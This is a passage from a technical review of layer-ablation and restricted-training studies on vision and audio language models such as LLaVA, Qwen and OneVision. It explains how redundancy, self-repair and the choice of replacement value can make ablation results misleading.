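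The gain from deleting layers 1–8 suggests that differences of two or three points may be noise, so the loss from layers 9–15 is uncertain. Still, the results show no sign that LLaVA needs the image in its last layers to write longer answers. But Selvakumar and colleagues found that blocking video or audio in the final layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B made its descriptions much worse. This late effect therefore probably doesn't occur in every model that writes more than one word. It may depend on the model, or on the mismatched soundtracks used in the Qwen experiment.

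### Replacing updates with an average

*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models*, published in October 2026, replaces the image tokens' updates instead of skipping them. The researchers ran 100 training examples through a model and stored the average output over the image tokens for each linear module in each layer. They calculated the average within each example first, so that large images wouldn't count for more:

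μ = (1 / N) × Σₙ (average output over the image tokens of example n)

Then they inserted these averages into a growing range of layers, starting from either the bottom or the top, and measured accuracy on another 100 examples.

The replaced modules include those that compute keys and values, so in an affected layer every image token gives the text tokens the same content, whatever the picture shows. Replacing the top layers is close to removing the image tokens from there onward, and replacing the bottom layers is close to having the image tokens skip those layers while the text tokens are blocked from accessing them. However, the text tokens can still attend to the image positions, which avoids some of the disruption that a knockout causes in the first layer.

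Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT lost little accuracy from replacement in many early and late layers. Accuracy fell much more when the range of layers reached the middle. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the most sensitive layers were roughly 14–21 of 36, or 39–58% depth.

Replacing the text tokens' outputs hurt performance at most layers. As with the text benchmarks, this is partly because the intervention included the last token. A fairer comparison with the image tokens would replace the outputs of every text token except the last.

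The paper also tested zeros, random noise and the output of a randomly chosen real token as replacements. The average did the least damage, so a sweep with zeros could make some layers look more important than a sweep with averages would, even in the same model and on the same questions.

To speed up a model, the researchers combined the longest safe range from the bottom with the longest safe range from the top. Each range had to keep accuracy within a chosen tolerance on its own. At a tolerance of 3%, this cut computation by 55% on average across four models and kept about 94% of their accuracy. But some losses were much larger than 3%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell from 59.8% to 50.6% on CV-Bench, which tests spatial understanding, and from 60.1% to 52.4% on questions about text in images.

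One likely reason is the small validation set. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a 3% loss is about two answers. The other likely reason is that the sweeps tested the lower and upper ranges separately. A model may cope without image processing in either the early or the late layers but fail when it loses both.

### Where the conflicts disappear

The table gives the main results with the exact intervention. Percentages show depth.

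| Study | Model | What the researchers removed | Located layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-Omni-30B | One layer, for all tokens | Layer 0 essential; no interior layer costs over 10 points |
| Palacios and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Five layers of image processing, plus access | Around 8 (25%) |
| Palacios and colleagues | OneVision-4B | Same | Around 16 (44%) |
| Palacios and colleagues | InternVL2-8B | Same | Around 12 (38%) |
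| Palacios and colleagues | Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | Extra layers outside a range | Those between 10 and 65 are enough |
| Fan, Zhao and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text's access to the image in a range | Large loss at 9–15 |
| Fan, Zhao and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image tokens from one layer onward | Still useful at 20, dispensable at 26 |
| Xin and colleagues | Three omni-modal models | Video and audio tokens from one layer onward | Needed up to 50%, dispensable after 80% |
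| Suharitdamrong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Video and audio tokens after one layer | Dispensable after 26 (72%) |
| *From Patching to Pruning* | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Image-specific updates and content, from the bottom or top | 14–21 (39–58%) |

The studies appear to disagree most about the early layers. Xin and colleagues describe these layers as critical for video and audio, while Palacios and colleagues find that skipping the first six has little effect. The results are compatible because Xin and colleagues delete the tokens permanently, whereas Palacios and colleagues make them available again from layer 6. A model that collects visual content mostly in its middle layers would produce both results.

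The importance of layer 0 in Qwen3-Omni doesn't contradict the skipping results either. Fan and colleagues removed the layer for both text and sound, while Palacios and colleagues left the text tokens' own processing in place. When Palacios and colleagues did skip early layers for text, their models failed too.

The finding that no single interior layer is essential is consistent with a sensitive middle region. Removing one layer leaves its neighbours to collect the same information, but removing five or more leaves far fewer layers that can do so. This compensation is one reason a small effect from removing a layer may not mean that the layer normally does little.

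The depths also differ because the designs detect different stages of the same process. A sliding window is most damaging at the layers where a model does most of its essential processing of the image. Removing the tokens becomes harmless only once that processing is nearly finished, so this method should point to a later layer. In LLaVA, the most damaging window is around layer 8, and the image tokens still have some value at layer 20.

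Other differences remain even when the designs match. Palacios and colleagues used the same windows and benchmarks for LLaVA and OneVision, but ablation did the most damage at 25% depth in one model and 44% in the other, which is probably a real difference between the models.

The size of the effect in LLaVA's first layers is also unresolved. When Fan, Zhao and colleagues blocked access to the image in layers 1–2 only, the GQA score fell by about 4.5 points, a fifth of what the image adds. Palacios and colleagues blocked access in the first six layers and also skipped image processing in them, yet the loss was less than a tenth of what the image adds. Their figure is an average over six benchmarks, so it could hide a larger loss on GQA. Running both interventions on the same questions would show whether the difference comes from the benchmarks or the implementations.

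## What a layer-ablation result does and does not establish

An ablation result can be badly misleading about whether a layer holds image content, though researchers often use it to draw that conclusion. A hypothetical three-layer model shows how this can happen.

### A toy model

The model receives a photograph of a dog and the question "Is this a dog?" One number in the residual stream represents the evidence for "yes", and it starts at 0. Layers A and B each add one unit of evidence from the image. Layer C takes nothing from the image and only multiplies the number by ten. The model answers "yes" if the final number is at least 5, so the number must be at least 0.5 before layer C.

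| Layers deleted | Evidence before C | Final number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 20 | Yes |
| A | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 2 | No |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | No |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | No |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | No |
| All three | 0 | 0 | No |

Researchers who deleted one layer at a time would wrongly conclude that C holds the image content and that A and B do nothing. Deleting A and B together would correct part of the mistake. Recording the final number instead of the answer would also help, because the number halves when either A or B is missing.

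### A small drop doesn't mean an empty layer

Fan and colleagues found that deleting single interior layers of Qwen3-Omni has little effect, and they conclude that retrieving the answer is distributed across the interior. The flat curve could also arise if the content were duplicated in two layers, or if the interior layers did little for the task. In the toy model, for example, if A were layer 10 and B were layer 25 of a 48-layer stack, deleting either one would leave the answer unchanged, even though those two layers hold all the image content.

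Because skipping image processing at layer 20 of LLaVA-1.5-7B has only a small effect, Fan, Zhao and colleagues similarly conclude that the processing there isn't essential, and that the model's dependence on vision may therefore not be continuous. The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow from it, because layer 20 may do useful work that neighbouring layers also do.

#### Redundant components

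*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of redundancy in the text model GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary". Three attention heads help it do so. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" was originally 2.57 logits, and deleting all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensated. Deleting all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

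To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them. They then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the toy model, deleting B changes the answer only if A is already gone, so its effect grows. Deleting C changes the answer whether or not A is present, so its effect doesn't grow. The effect of deleting a layer that does nothing stays at zero.

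This method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. General damage to the model could have explained some of this result, so the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real set in damage to the task, change in output and depth. When they removed these sets instead, the method ranked the backups correctly only about 40% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The backups therefore became important because of which heads were missing, not because of general damage.

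Gong and colleagues also prove that deleting a single component can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from a useless component. The two can have identical activations and gradients, and no effect when deleted, but still behave differently once the main component is gone.

#### Content that passes through

Skipping a layer preserves everything that earlier layers added. If the image tokens already represent "dog" when they leave the encoder, that information is still available at layer 4 when layer 3 is skipped.

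Palacios and colleagues skipped the first six layers for image tokens with little loss. This shows that the models didn't need the updates from those layers, but the image tokens could still have contained useful content all along.

*Skip-It?* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) proposes conditions for identifying redundant layers without measuring task performance. By these conditions, both early and late image tokens were redundant in several models, and the predictions matched the actual drops in performance. The conditions help engineers decide what to skip, but a redundant layer or token can still contain information.

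#### Self-repair

After a deletion, the remaining components can also change what they contribute and offset part of its effect, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter text model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

For each layer, the researchers compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's most likely next word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be at least as large because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

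When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward modules, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

This model showed self-repair even though Google DeepMind had trained it without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Some researchers had suspected that dropout caused self-repair. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important components may be the ones that appear most robust to ablation.

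#### Backups or counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that the components that compensate for a deletion already oppose a signal in the intact model, and that the deletion only ends this opposition. They call these components counterweights. Their explanation is simpler than the one the term "self-repair" suggests, in which a network reacts to damage.

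Suppose layer A adds one unit to the model's output, but deleting A lowers that output by only 0.4. A later component may always subtract 0.6 of whatever A adds, so that A's net contribution is only 0.4. Or a backup component may do nothing while A works and supply 0.6 when A is gone. Deleting A gives the same result in both cases, but halving A's output doesn't. The model's output would fall by 0.2 in the first case, because the subtraction would halve too, and by 0.5 in the second, if the backup stayed off until A's signal disappeared.

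Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed a signal by degrees. They gave four text models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, pairs of statements that differed in one detail, which made one true and the other false. The models had to answer "true" or "false". In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers weakened the signal in these neurons step by step, then reversed it. At each step, they measured how much later components contributed to the right answer. For each component, they fitted

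contribution = own + γ × dose

The dose is +1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal is removed, and −1 when the signal has its value for the opposite statement. The "own" term doesn't depend on the signal. A negative γ indicates a counterweight, and a positive γ indicates a relay, which passes the signal on.

The researchers fitted straight lines to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation there, depending on the model. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The proportion may differ elsewhere, because the researchers selected components whose output raised or lowered the scores of words about truth or falsity.

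They could also partly predict the size of γ from the model's weights alone, by measuring how closely a component's input directions matched the main neurons' output. This makes it less likely that the experiment itself created the connection.

There is good evidence that much of the apparent self-repair in this task is proportional and exists before any deletion. But Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out components that activate only after damage. They also tested GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues treat the backups in that circuit as dormant. Because the other three heads did not follow the rule, both explanations remain possible.

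Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the sources of repair in GPT-2 XL. They wrote the loss that reaches the output as

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the ablation removes. R is the gain from known suppression heads, which normally suppress the predicted name and now suppress it less. B is the net change in all other components, and N is the effect of the model's final normalisation. Deleting the ten most important heads for retrieving the name produced a total repair of 0.97 logits. R supplied only a third of this (0.32) and B supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for N. The 0.51 could include other components that normally suppress the name, so it doesn't prove that dormant backups exist.

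Repair also varied with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after deletions that removed 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. Similar damage could therefore look harmless in a small model but serious in a large one.

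These self-repair experiments all used text models, so the measured amounts of repair may not apply to image or audio tokens. They are still a reason for caution when comparing ablation curves from multimodal models of different sizes.

### A large drop doesn't mean stored content

#### General damage

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) give an extreme example of damage that has little to do with images. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe photographs of ten kinds of object and ranked its neurons by how strongly they activated. They then set the highest-ranked neurons to zero, one after another.

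Deleting four neurons in the output stage of the language model's feed-forward modules raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from between 2 and 3 to more than 10,000. Two of the neurons were in layer 1 and two in layer 30, counting from 0. Deleting equal numbers of other neurons, chosen at random, had a negligible effect. The same four neurons were critical for every kind of object, from dogs to pencil boxes.

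The model collapsed even when Lu and colleagues gave it text alone. If they had measured only whether it named the dog, they could have concluded that these neurons stored visual concepts. The neurons might be related to the extremely large values that Kang and colleagues found in two positions of LLaVA's attention-sink vectors, but Lu and colleagues don't test this.

When Lu and colleagues instead deleted neurons in the parts that process images (the vision encoder or the connector), perplexity rose at most about fivefold. But the CLIP score, which measures how well a description matches its image, fell to the level of unrelated descriptions. This drop required deleting 61–97% of the connector's neurons or 17–30% of the encoder's.

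Measuring both perplexity and the CLIP score is therefore useful, but sometimes someone also has to read the answers. As Lu and colleagues deleted the critical language neurons, the CLIP score fell from 31 to 21 before perplexity rose. By then, the descriptions already contained meaningless fragments such as "archivi". From the two scores alone, this damage to language would have looked like a loss of vision.

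#### The missing control for layer 0

Deleting layer 0 of Qwen3-Omni affected its processing of the question as well as the sound, so a text-only control would help show how much of the 65-point loss came from the effect on the sound.

Fan and colleagues report no deletion test with text alone. In another experiment, they replaced each recording with a caption written by the model and asked the same question. They could have deleted each layer in that version too. If deleting layer 0 also ruined the answers based on captions, the 65 points would be little evidence about sound.

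#### Layers that prepare the way

A layer can be essential to later layers without containing the content they use. For example, to answer "What colour is the dog's collar?", an early layer might combine the words "dog's" and "collar" so that a later layer attends to the right image patches. Deleting the early layer would spoil the answer, even if that layer had handled no visual information.

McGrath and colleagues found that early layers in Chinchilla had large total effects on the predicted word but almost no direct effect. These layers mattered because later layers used their output.

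#### Inputs the later layers have never seen

If image tokens skip layers 8–12, layer 13 receives the vectors that entered layer 8. During training, it always received vectors that layers 8–12 had updated. The model may answer incorrectly because layer 13 can't use the earlier vectors, even if they contain all the necessary information.

Outdated vectors could explain part of the drop that Palacios and colleagues found in the middle layers. One way to check is to add each layer's average update instead of skipping the layer. This preserves the changes that all image tokens usually undergo and removes only those specific to the image. *From Patching to Pruning* used averages and also found the middle layers most sensitive, so outdated vectors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the two studies tested different models, so they can't show how much of the drop in any one model comes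 from outdated vectors.

### The replacement value changes the result

Ahmad and colleagues offer a way to calculate how far a replacement moves a signal. Suppose a neuron helps distinguish true statements from false ones. Its activation is 4 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. For a replacement value v, the dose is

dose = 2(m − v) / D

Here m is the midpoint of the two activations, and D is the partner's activation minus the tested statement's. For the true statement, m is 3 and D is 2 − 4 = −2. The normal activation of 4 gives 2(3 − 4) / −2 = +1. Replacing it with 3.5, perhaps the average over a dataset, gives +0.5, so half the signal remains. Replacing it with zero gives −3, which reverses the signal and makes it three times as strong.

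The table adds an invented counterweight with a contribution of 0.1 − 0.5 × dose.

| Replacement | Dose | Counterweight's contribution | Apparent repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (normal value) | +1 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 3.5 | +0.5 | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 (midpoint) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 (partner's value) | −1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0 | −3 | 1.60 | 2.00 |

The network is the same in every row, but the apparent repair is eight times as large with zero as with 3.5. (The last row assumes that the line continues beyond −1. In the real models, the response levelled off, so the true figure would probably be lower.)

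Setting the activation to zero has the opposite effect on the false statement. That statement's normal activation is 2 and its partner's is 4, so D is +2 and the dose is +3. Zeroing the activation therefore triples the signal for "false" instead of deleting it. Averaging the results for the two statements could hide both effects.

#### Averages and donors

Replacing an activation with its average usually removes the signal more cleanly. If the dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements, the dose averages about 0. The dose for an individual pair can still be far from 0, because its formula divides by D, which is small when the pair's two activations are similar. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

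Resampling replaces the activation with one from another input, called a donor. Suppose half the donors are true statements and half are false. For a true statement, a true donor gives a dose near +1, which hardly changes the signal, and a false donor gives a dose near −1, which reverses it. McGrath and colleagues used 15 donors for each prompt and still found that the effect varied a lot from donor to donor.

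Replacing a layer's activations with those from a donor photograph also adds competing content. If activations from a photograph of a cat replace those from a photograph of a dog, the model may answer "cat" because it uses the new information. This tests whether the layer can determine which animal the model names. Replacing the activations with an average tests whether the model can still name the animal without specific information from that layer.

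#### Skipping as zero replacement

Skipping a layer is the same as setting the outputs of its attention and feed-forward modules to zero. The layer's output has components along thousands of directions, each with its own midpoint, so skipping the layer may remove the signal along one direction, reverse it along another and amplify it along a third.

| Replacement | Dose for one direction | Main problem |
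|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2m / D | Can reverse or amplify the signal |
| Average | About 0 over a balanced set, but uneven between pairs | May leave or reverse the signal for a particular input |
| Resampled | Near +1 or −1 with two balanced classes | Results vary with the donor, which can add competing content |
| Skip | As for zero, but different for every direction | Removes general changes of form along with content |

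The best ablation method depends on the question. An engineer who wants to drop a layer to save time should test skipping it, because the faster model will skip it too. A researcher who wants to know whether a layer supplies content should start by replacing its output with an average, then check whether using zeros or outputs from other inputs identifies the same layers.

The formula comes from text models with two possible answers. Ahmad and colleagues extend it mathematically to more than two answers, but only by assuming that later components respond linearly.

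### How the measurement can mislead

#### Window width

Deleting several neighbouring layers at once solves the redundancy problem only if the redundant layers are close enough to be deleted together. Suppose A is layer 8 and B is layer 20 of a 32-layer model. No window of five layers contains both, so the curve would be flat at both layers even though the model needs at least one of them.

Skipping image processing over a growing range of layers can detect the pair but mislead researchers about its location. The answer fails only at layer 20 if the range grows from the bottom up, and only at layer 8 if it grows from the top down. Each test identifies one layer and makes the other look unimportant. Skipping two separate windows of layers at a time would reveal both.

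Window width also affects comparisons between studies or inputs. Palacios and colleagues used windows of five layers for images but four for text, so the magnitudes of the two sets of curves aren't directly comparable.

#### Rescaled scores

Palacios and colleagues rescale their scores to measure how much of the image's benefit remains, so the size of a loss depends on how much the image helps on each benchmark.

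| Benchmark (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | With image | Without image | Rescaled loss from a 2-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, English | 64.5 | 19.5 | 0.04 |
| GQA | 61.9 | 39.1 | 0.09 |
| ScienceQA | 67.8 | 64.3 | 0.57 |

On ScienceQA, a two-point drop could easily be noise, but it would look like the loss of more than half the visual information. Palacios and colleagues didn't include ScienceQA in their skipping tests, and every benchmark they did include has a much larger gap between scores with and without the image. Averaging over those benchmarks still gives a lost point more weight where the image helps less.

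Rescaled scores can also help reveal general damage. Palacios and colleagues note that some of their scores fell below 0, which means the ablation lowered performance more than removing the image from every layer did. Missing visual information can't easily explain the extra loss. The loss may be noise, or the partly processed image tokens may push the model toward wrong answers.

#### Testing only correct answers

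Many studies keep only the questions that a model originally answered correctly. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, kept only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly. This filtering makes sense when the aim is to explain a correct answer. But accuracy on such a set starts at 100%, so ablation can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and picks at random on the other 40. About 10 of the random picks are right, for a total of 70 correct answers. Ablating a layer then changes the picks at random but leaves the 60 reliable answers intact. Accuracy on all 100 questions stays at about 70%. But if the test includes only the 70 questions the model originally answered correctly, only 2 or 3 of the 10 correct random picks remain right, and accuracy falls from 100% to about 89%. The layer would seem to matter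 for 11% of the answers, although ablating it changed only random picks.

Testing every question has the opposite weakness, because new correct answers can offset new mistakes in the accuracy score. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which compressed models had similar accuracy to the originals, even though some answers had changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Reporting the two kinds of change separately avoids this problem. Researchers can also test the original model on several wordings of each question and keep only the questions it answers correctly in every wording, which removes many lucky guesses.

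### What a sound result may claim

A single ablation supports only the claim that a particular replacement, at particular layers and tokens, changed one model's score on one task by a certain amount.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can do this task without the layer | A skip on enough questions to rule out a meaningful loss, including questions that the model first got wrong |
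| The layer does no useful work on images | Joint deletions with nearby and distant layers, a continuous score as well as accuracy, and a test for self-repair |
| The layer matters for images or sound in particular | The same deletion with a caption in place of the image or sound, a check that the model still writes normally, and a deletion for image or audio tokens only |
| The layer matters more than others | Deletions of the same size elsewhere, including sets that do similar damage, with more than one replacement |
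| The loss comes from missing content | Similar results with averages and donors, and a recovery when researchers restore the layer's original output |
| The content forms in the layer | Evidence that the content is missing from all the layer's inputs and present in its output, and a patch showing that later layers use it |

To test for self-repair, researchers can hold the later components at the outputs they had in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues did this to the backup heads after deleting the main ones, the preference for "Mary" fell sharply. If performance stays high with the later components held fixed, self-repair in those components can't be the reason.

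The last claim is the hardest to support. Probes can miss information that is present, and attention can bring in "dog" from another token, so researchers would need to use more than one method to check the input at every token the layer can attend to.

Palacios and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are necessary and are the "main locus of cross-modal communication". Their design guards well against general damage to the model because it leaves the processing of text tokens in place. They also measured performance without images and ran separate attention knockouts. But they used only one kind of replacement and didn't delete separate windows of layers together. Their ablations support the claim that, on these benchmarks, LLaVA, OneVision and InternVL2 can't fully make up for losing image processing and access in five middle layers. The ablations don't show that the meaning of the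 image forms in those layers, or that it is absent from the layers the models can do without.

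## Whether the located layers are the ones worth training or editing

If a range of layers is where a model combines images with text, training only that range should improve the model about as much as training every layer, and training other layers should improve it less. This matters to developers because training fewer layers saves time and memory.

Unlike ablation, restricted training leaves the layers it doesn't train working. They keep their old weights and still process every token, so information about the image can still pass through them. A convincing test therefore needs four runs: one training every layer, one training only the located layers, one training the same number of other layers, and one training no layers. The last run shows how much the connector can learn alone.

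### Training the middle layers of LLaVA and OneVision

Palacios and colleagues repeated the stage of training in which a model learns to answer questions about images, using 665,000 examples for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 780,000 for OneVision-4B. Their earlier experiments had pointed to the middle layers of each model, so they trained only layers 6–16 of LLaVA (11 of 32) and layers 8–25 of OneVision (18 of 36). In separate runs, they trained only the remaining layers. The table gives scores on 20 benchmarks as a percentage of the fully trained model's scores.

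| | LLaVA 6–16 | LLaVA, other layers | OneVision 8–25 | OneVision, other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |
| Multiple choice | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open-ended questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Matching captions to images | 101.1 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Writing captions | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Training time | 86.1 | 92.4 | 75.7 | 79.0 |

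The middle layers did better overall in both models, even though LLaVA's other layers outnumber them by almost two to one. The middle layers did better in both models on 14 of the 20 benchmarks, and there was no benchmark on which the other layers did better in both.

The results from Palacios and colleagues show that a developer can train only the middle layers and lose almost nothing. They call these layers "sufficient" for multimodal integration, but by that standard OneVision's other layers are nearly sufficient too, at 98.0% compared with 98.9% for LLaVA's middle layers. Every run also trained the connector, and the OneVision runs trained the image encoder as well, so some of the learning happened outside the language model. OneVision's standard recipe also includes an earlier stage that trains every layer on image–text pairs. If the restricted runs started after that stage, the outer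 layers had already adapted to images.

Part of LLaVA's larger gap probably has nothing to do with vision, because training the outer layers did about as much harm to text as to images. On six text-only benchmarks, the model with trained middle layers kept 99.4% of the fully trained model's performance, while the model with trained outer layers kept only 91.7%. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 60.5% to 41.9%. Those runs also trained the input and output vocabulary matrices, which may have caused some of the harm. OneVision lost nothing on text, so its smaller gap is cleaner evidence.

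Palacios and colleagues also used four other models to measure how much each benchmark depends on the image. The middle layers' advantage tended to be larger on benchmarks that depended more on the image, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 in both LLaVA and OneVision. General damage to the model wouldn't easily produce that pattern.

### Eight layers at a time

The outer layers form two separate blocks, and in LLaVA they outnumber the located layers, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Palacios and colleagues therefore also trained windows of eight consecutive layers at different depths. Windows in the early to middle layers, which largely overlap with the located ranges, did best in both models. This is better evidence that depth matters, but it doesn't support their claim that a window's position matters more than its size, because all these windows were the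 same size.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Activating Distributed Visual Region within LLMs for Efficient and Effective Vision-Language Training*, compared selections of eight of the 32 layers in Bunny-Llama-3-8B-V, including one whose layers weren't consecutive.

| Layers trained | Average of ten benchmarks | Share of full training |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 62.2 | 100% |
| 0, 4, 8, 12, 18, 22, 26, 30 | 61.8 | 99.3% |
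| 0–7 | 60.2 | 96.9% |
| 8–15 | 60.5 | 97.3% |
| 16–23 | 59.5 | 95.8% |
| 24–31 | 58.3 | 93.7% |

(The paper prints 57.3 for the last row, but its ten scores average 58.3.)

Layers 8–15 were the best consecutive block, which fits the results for LLaVA and OneVision, but the spread-out layers beat every block. The same spread-out selection reached 99.0% of full training in LLaVA-1.5-7B, although only two of its eight layers, 8 and 12, fall within layers 6–16. The benchmarks and training methods differ from those of Palacios and colleagues, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a developer clearly doesn't have to concentrate training in the middle layers.

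Choosing layers by how much attention they gave to the image didn't help either. That selection scored 60.2 in Bunny, the same as taking the first eight layers.

Wang and colleagues also trained only the last layer, along with the connector. Bunny reached 92% of its fully trained performance and LLaVA reached 86%. The last layer's updates to the image tokens can't affect the answer, so the models must have done nearly all their visual processing with the newly trained connector and unchanged language weights. Differences between runs that train only some layers look small partly because even this minimal training achieves most of the full performance.

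### Layers for counting, locating and reading

A model might also use different layers for different visual tasks. Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, tested this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, using pairs of images that differed in one respect. While the model generated its answer about one image, they replaced the image information stored at a single layer with that from the other image and measured how often the answer changed.

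| Task | Difference between the images | What counts as a change | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | Photograph or blank canvas | The model says the object is absent | 0–10, with some effect in later layers |
| Counting | Number of objects | A different number | About 12 (87.4% changed) |
| Locating an object | Its position | A box around the new position | 18 (100%) |
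| Reading | The written word | Different text | 22 (92.8%) |

The result for locating objects is the most convincing, because the model had to give the new position. In the counting and reading tests, any change in the answer was scored as an effect, so a swap that only confused the model would score the same as one that conveyed the new number or word. The layer boundaries are also imprecise. The paper says each function usually occupies two or three layers, but it places counting at layers 14–16 in its introduction and at about layer 12 in its results.

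Removing image tokens from the top layers gave a similar order. When the tokens were removed from the last eight layers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at about 86% on POPE, which asks whether objects are present, but fell from 82.8% to 15.3% on TextVQA, which requires reading. Removing them from only the last four layers still lowered the TextVQA score by almost nine points. The layer after which a model no longer needs the image therefore depends on what the user asks, and a removal point chosen on general questions may be too early for documents and signs.

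#### Training by function

Shi and colleagues then used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial questions. They trained either all the layers, only the 12 layers where swapping had changed any counting answers (10–17 and 20–23), or only the other 16. The spatial score below is the unweighted average of scores on four tasks, one of which is counting.

| Layers trained | Spatial tasks | Counting alone | Other benchmarks |
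|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| All | 85.4 | 70.9 | 74.3 |
| Counting layers | 85.5 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| Other layers | 83.8 | 69.0 | 74.0 |

The counting results are the best evidence for the method. Training the counting layers added 4.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the other layers and 2.9 for all layers. Across the four spatial tasks, training the counting layers only tied with full training, though the paper's own averages give it a small lead (85.0 to 84.4). In the 3B model, the spatial averages for all three kinds of training were within a point of one another.

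The paper also reports that training by function prevents models from forgetting other skills, but full LoRA training caused little forgetting. It raised the 7B model's average on the other benchmarks by one point and lowered the 3B model's by only 0.4.

#### Selecting data by layer

Shi and colleagues used the same idea to choose training examples. For an example with the correct answer y, they calculated

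R(k) = P(y | image available up to layer k) / P(y | image available up to layer k−1)

For instance, if access at layer 20 raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, R(20) is 3. They grouped examples by the layer where R was highest and drew equally from each group.

Training LLaVA on 20% of its usual data, chosen this way, preserved 99.5% of full performance on tasks that depend on shallow layers and 97.4% on tasks that depend on deep ones. A random 20% preserved 97.3% and 93.1%. This gain is useful, but the groups could produce it without corresponding to visual functions, because drawing equally from almost any sensible grouping gives a more varied set of examples than random selection does.

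### Feeding images and sound in later

Training only some of the layers still leaves all of them running. *DeepInsert* (Choraria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by keeping image or audio tokens out of the early layers. Text passes through every layer, the image or audio tokens join it at a chosen layer, and the model trains this way from the start.

LLaVA-1.5 matched or slightly beat the ordinary design on average when images were inserted at layer 4. Inserting them at layer 8 lowered average performance by about 1% but saved a quarter of the image processing in the 7B model and a fifth in the 13B model. This agrees with the finding that LLaVA loses little when image tokens skip the first six layers, and shows that training can recover much of the remaining loss.

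The audio results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the middle layers are essential. Choraria and colleagues tested LTU, an audio model built on a 32-layer language model, on classifying and describing sounds. Inserting the audio at layer 4 gave the best average, but the model stayed fairly competitive even when the audio entered at layer 24. In that case, the last eight layers had learned to combine sound and text on their own. LTU's encoder specialises in audio, so it may already have recognised most of the sounds and left the language model only to name them.

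In *ViCA*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same restrictions to LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without retraining. The percentages are averages over four benchmarks, relative to the ordinary model.

| Restriction | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No attention updates to image tokens | 91.7% | 100.2% |
| No feed-forward updates to image tokens | 71.2% | 99.2% |
| Text can attend to the image in only eight layers (0–1, 7–11 and 14) | 93.5% | 99.5% |

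The feed-forward updates look essential before retraining and almost unnecessary after it. An ablation shows how an existing model depends on its layers, but a model trained under the restriction can learn to do the same work differently. To find out whether the eight layers in the last row are special, researchers would also have to retrain the model with access only in the other 24.

### Models without an encoder

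In some newer models, the early layers can't be optional in the same way, because no encoder has processed the image before them. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied two such models in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. One of them, the 48-layer Gemma-4 12B, cuts an image into patches of 48 × 48 pixels and a recording into 40-millisecond pieces, then turns each patch or piece into a token with a single linear step.

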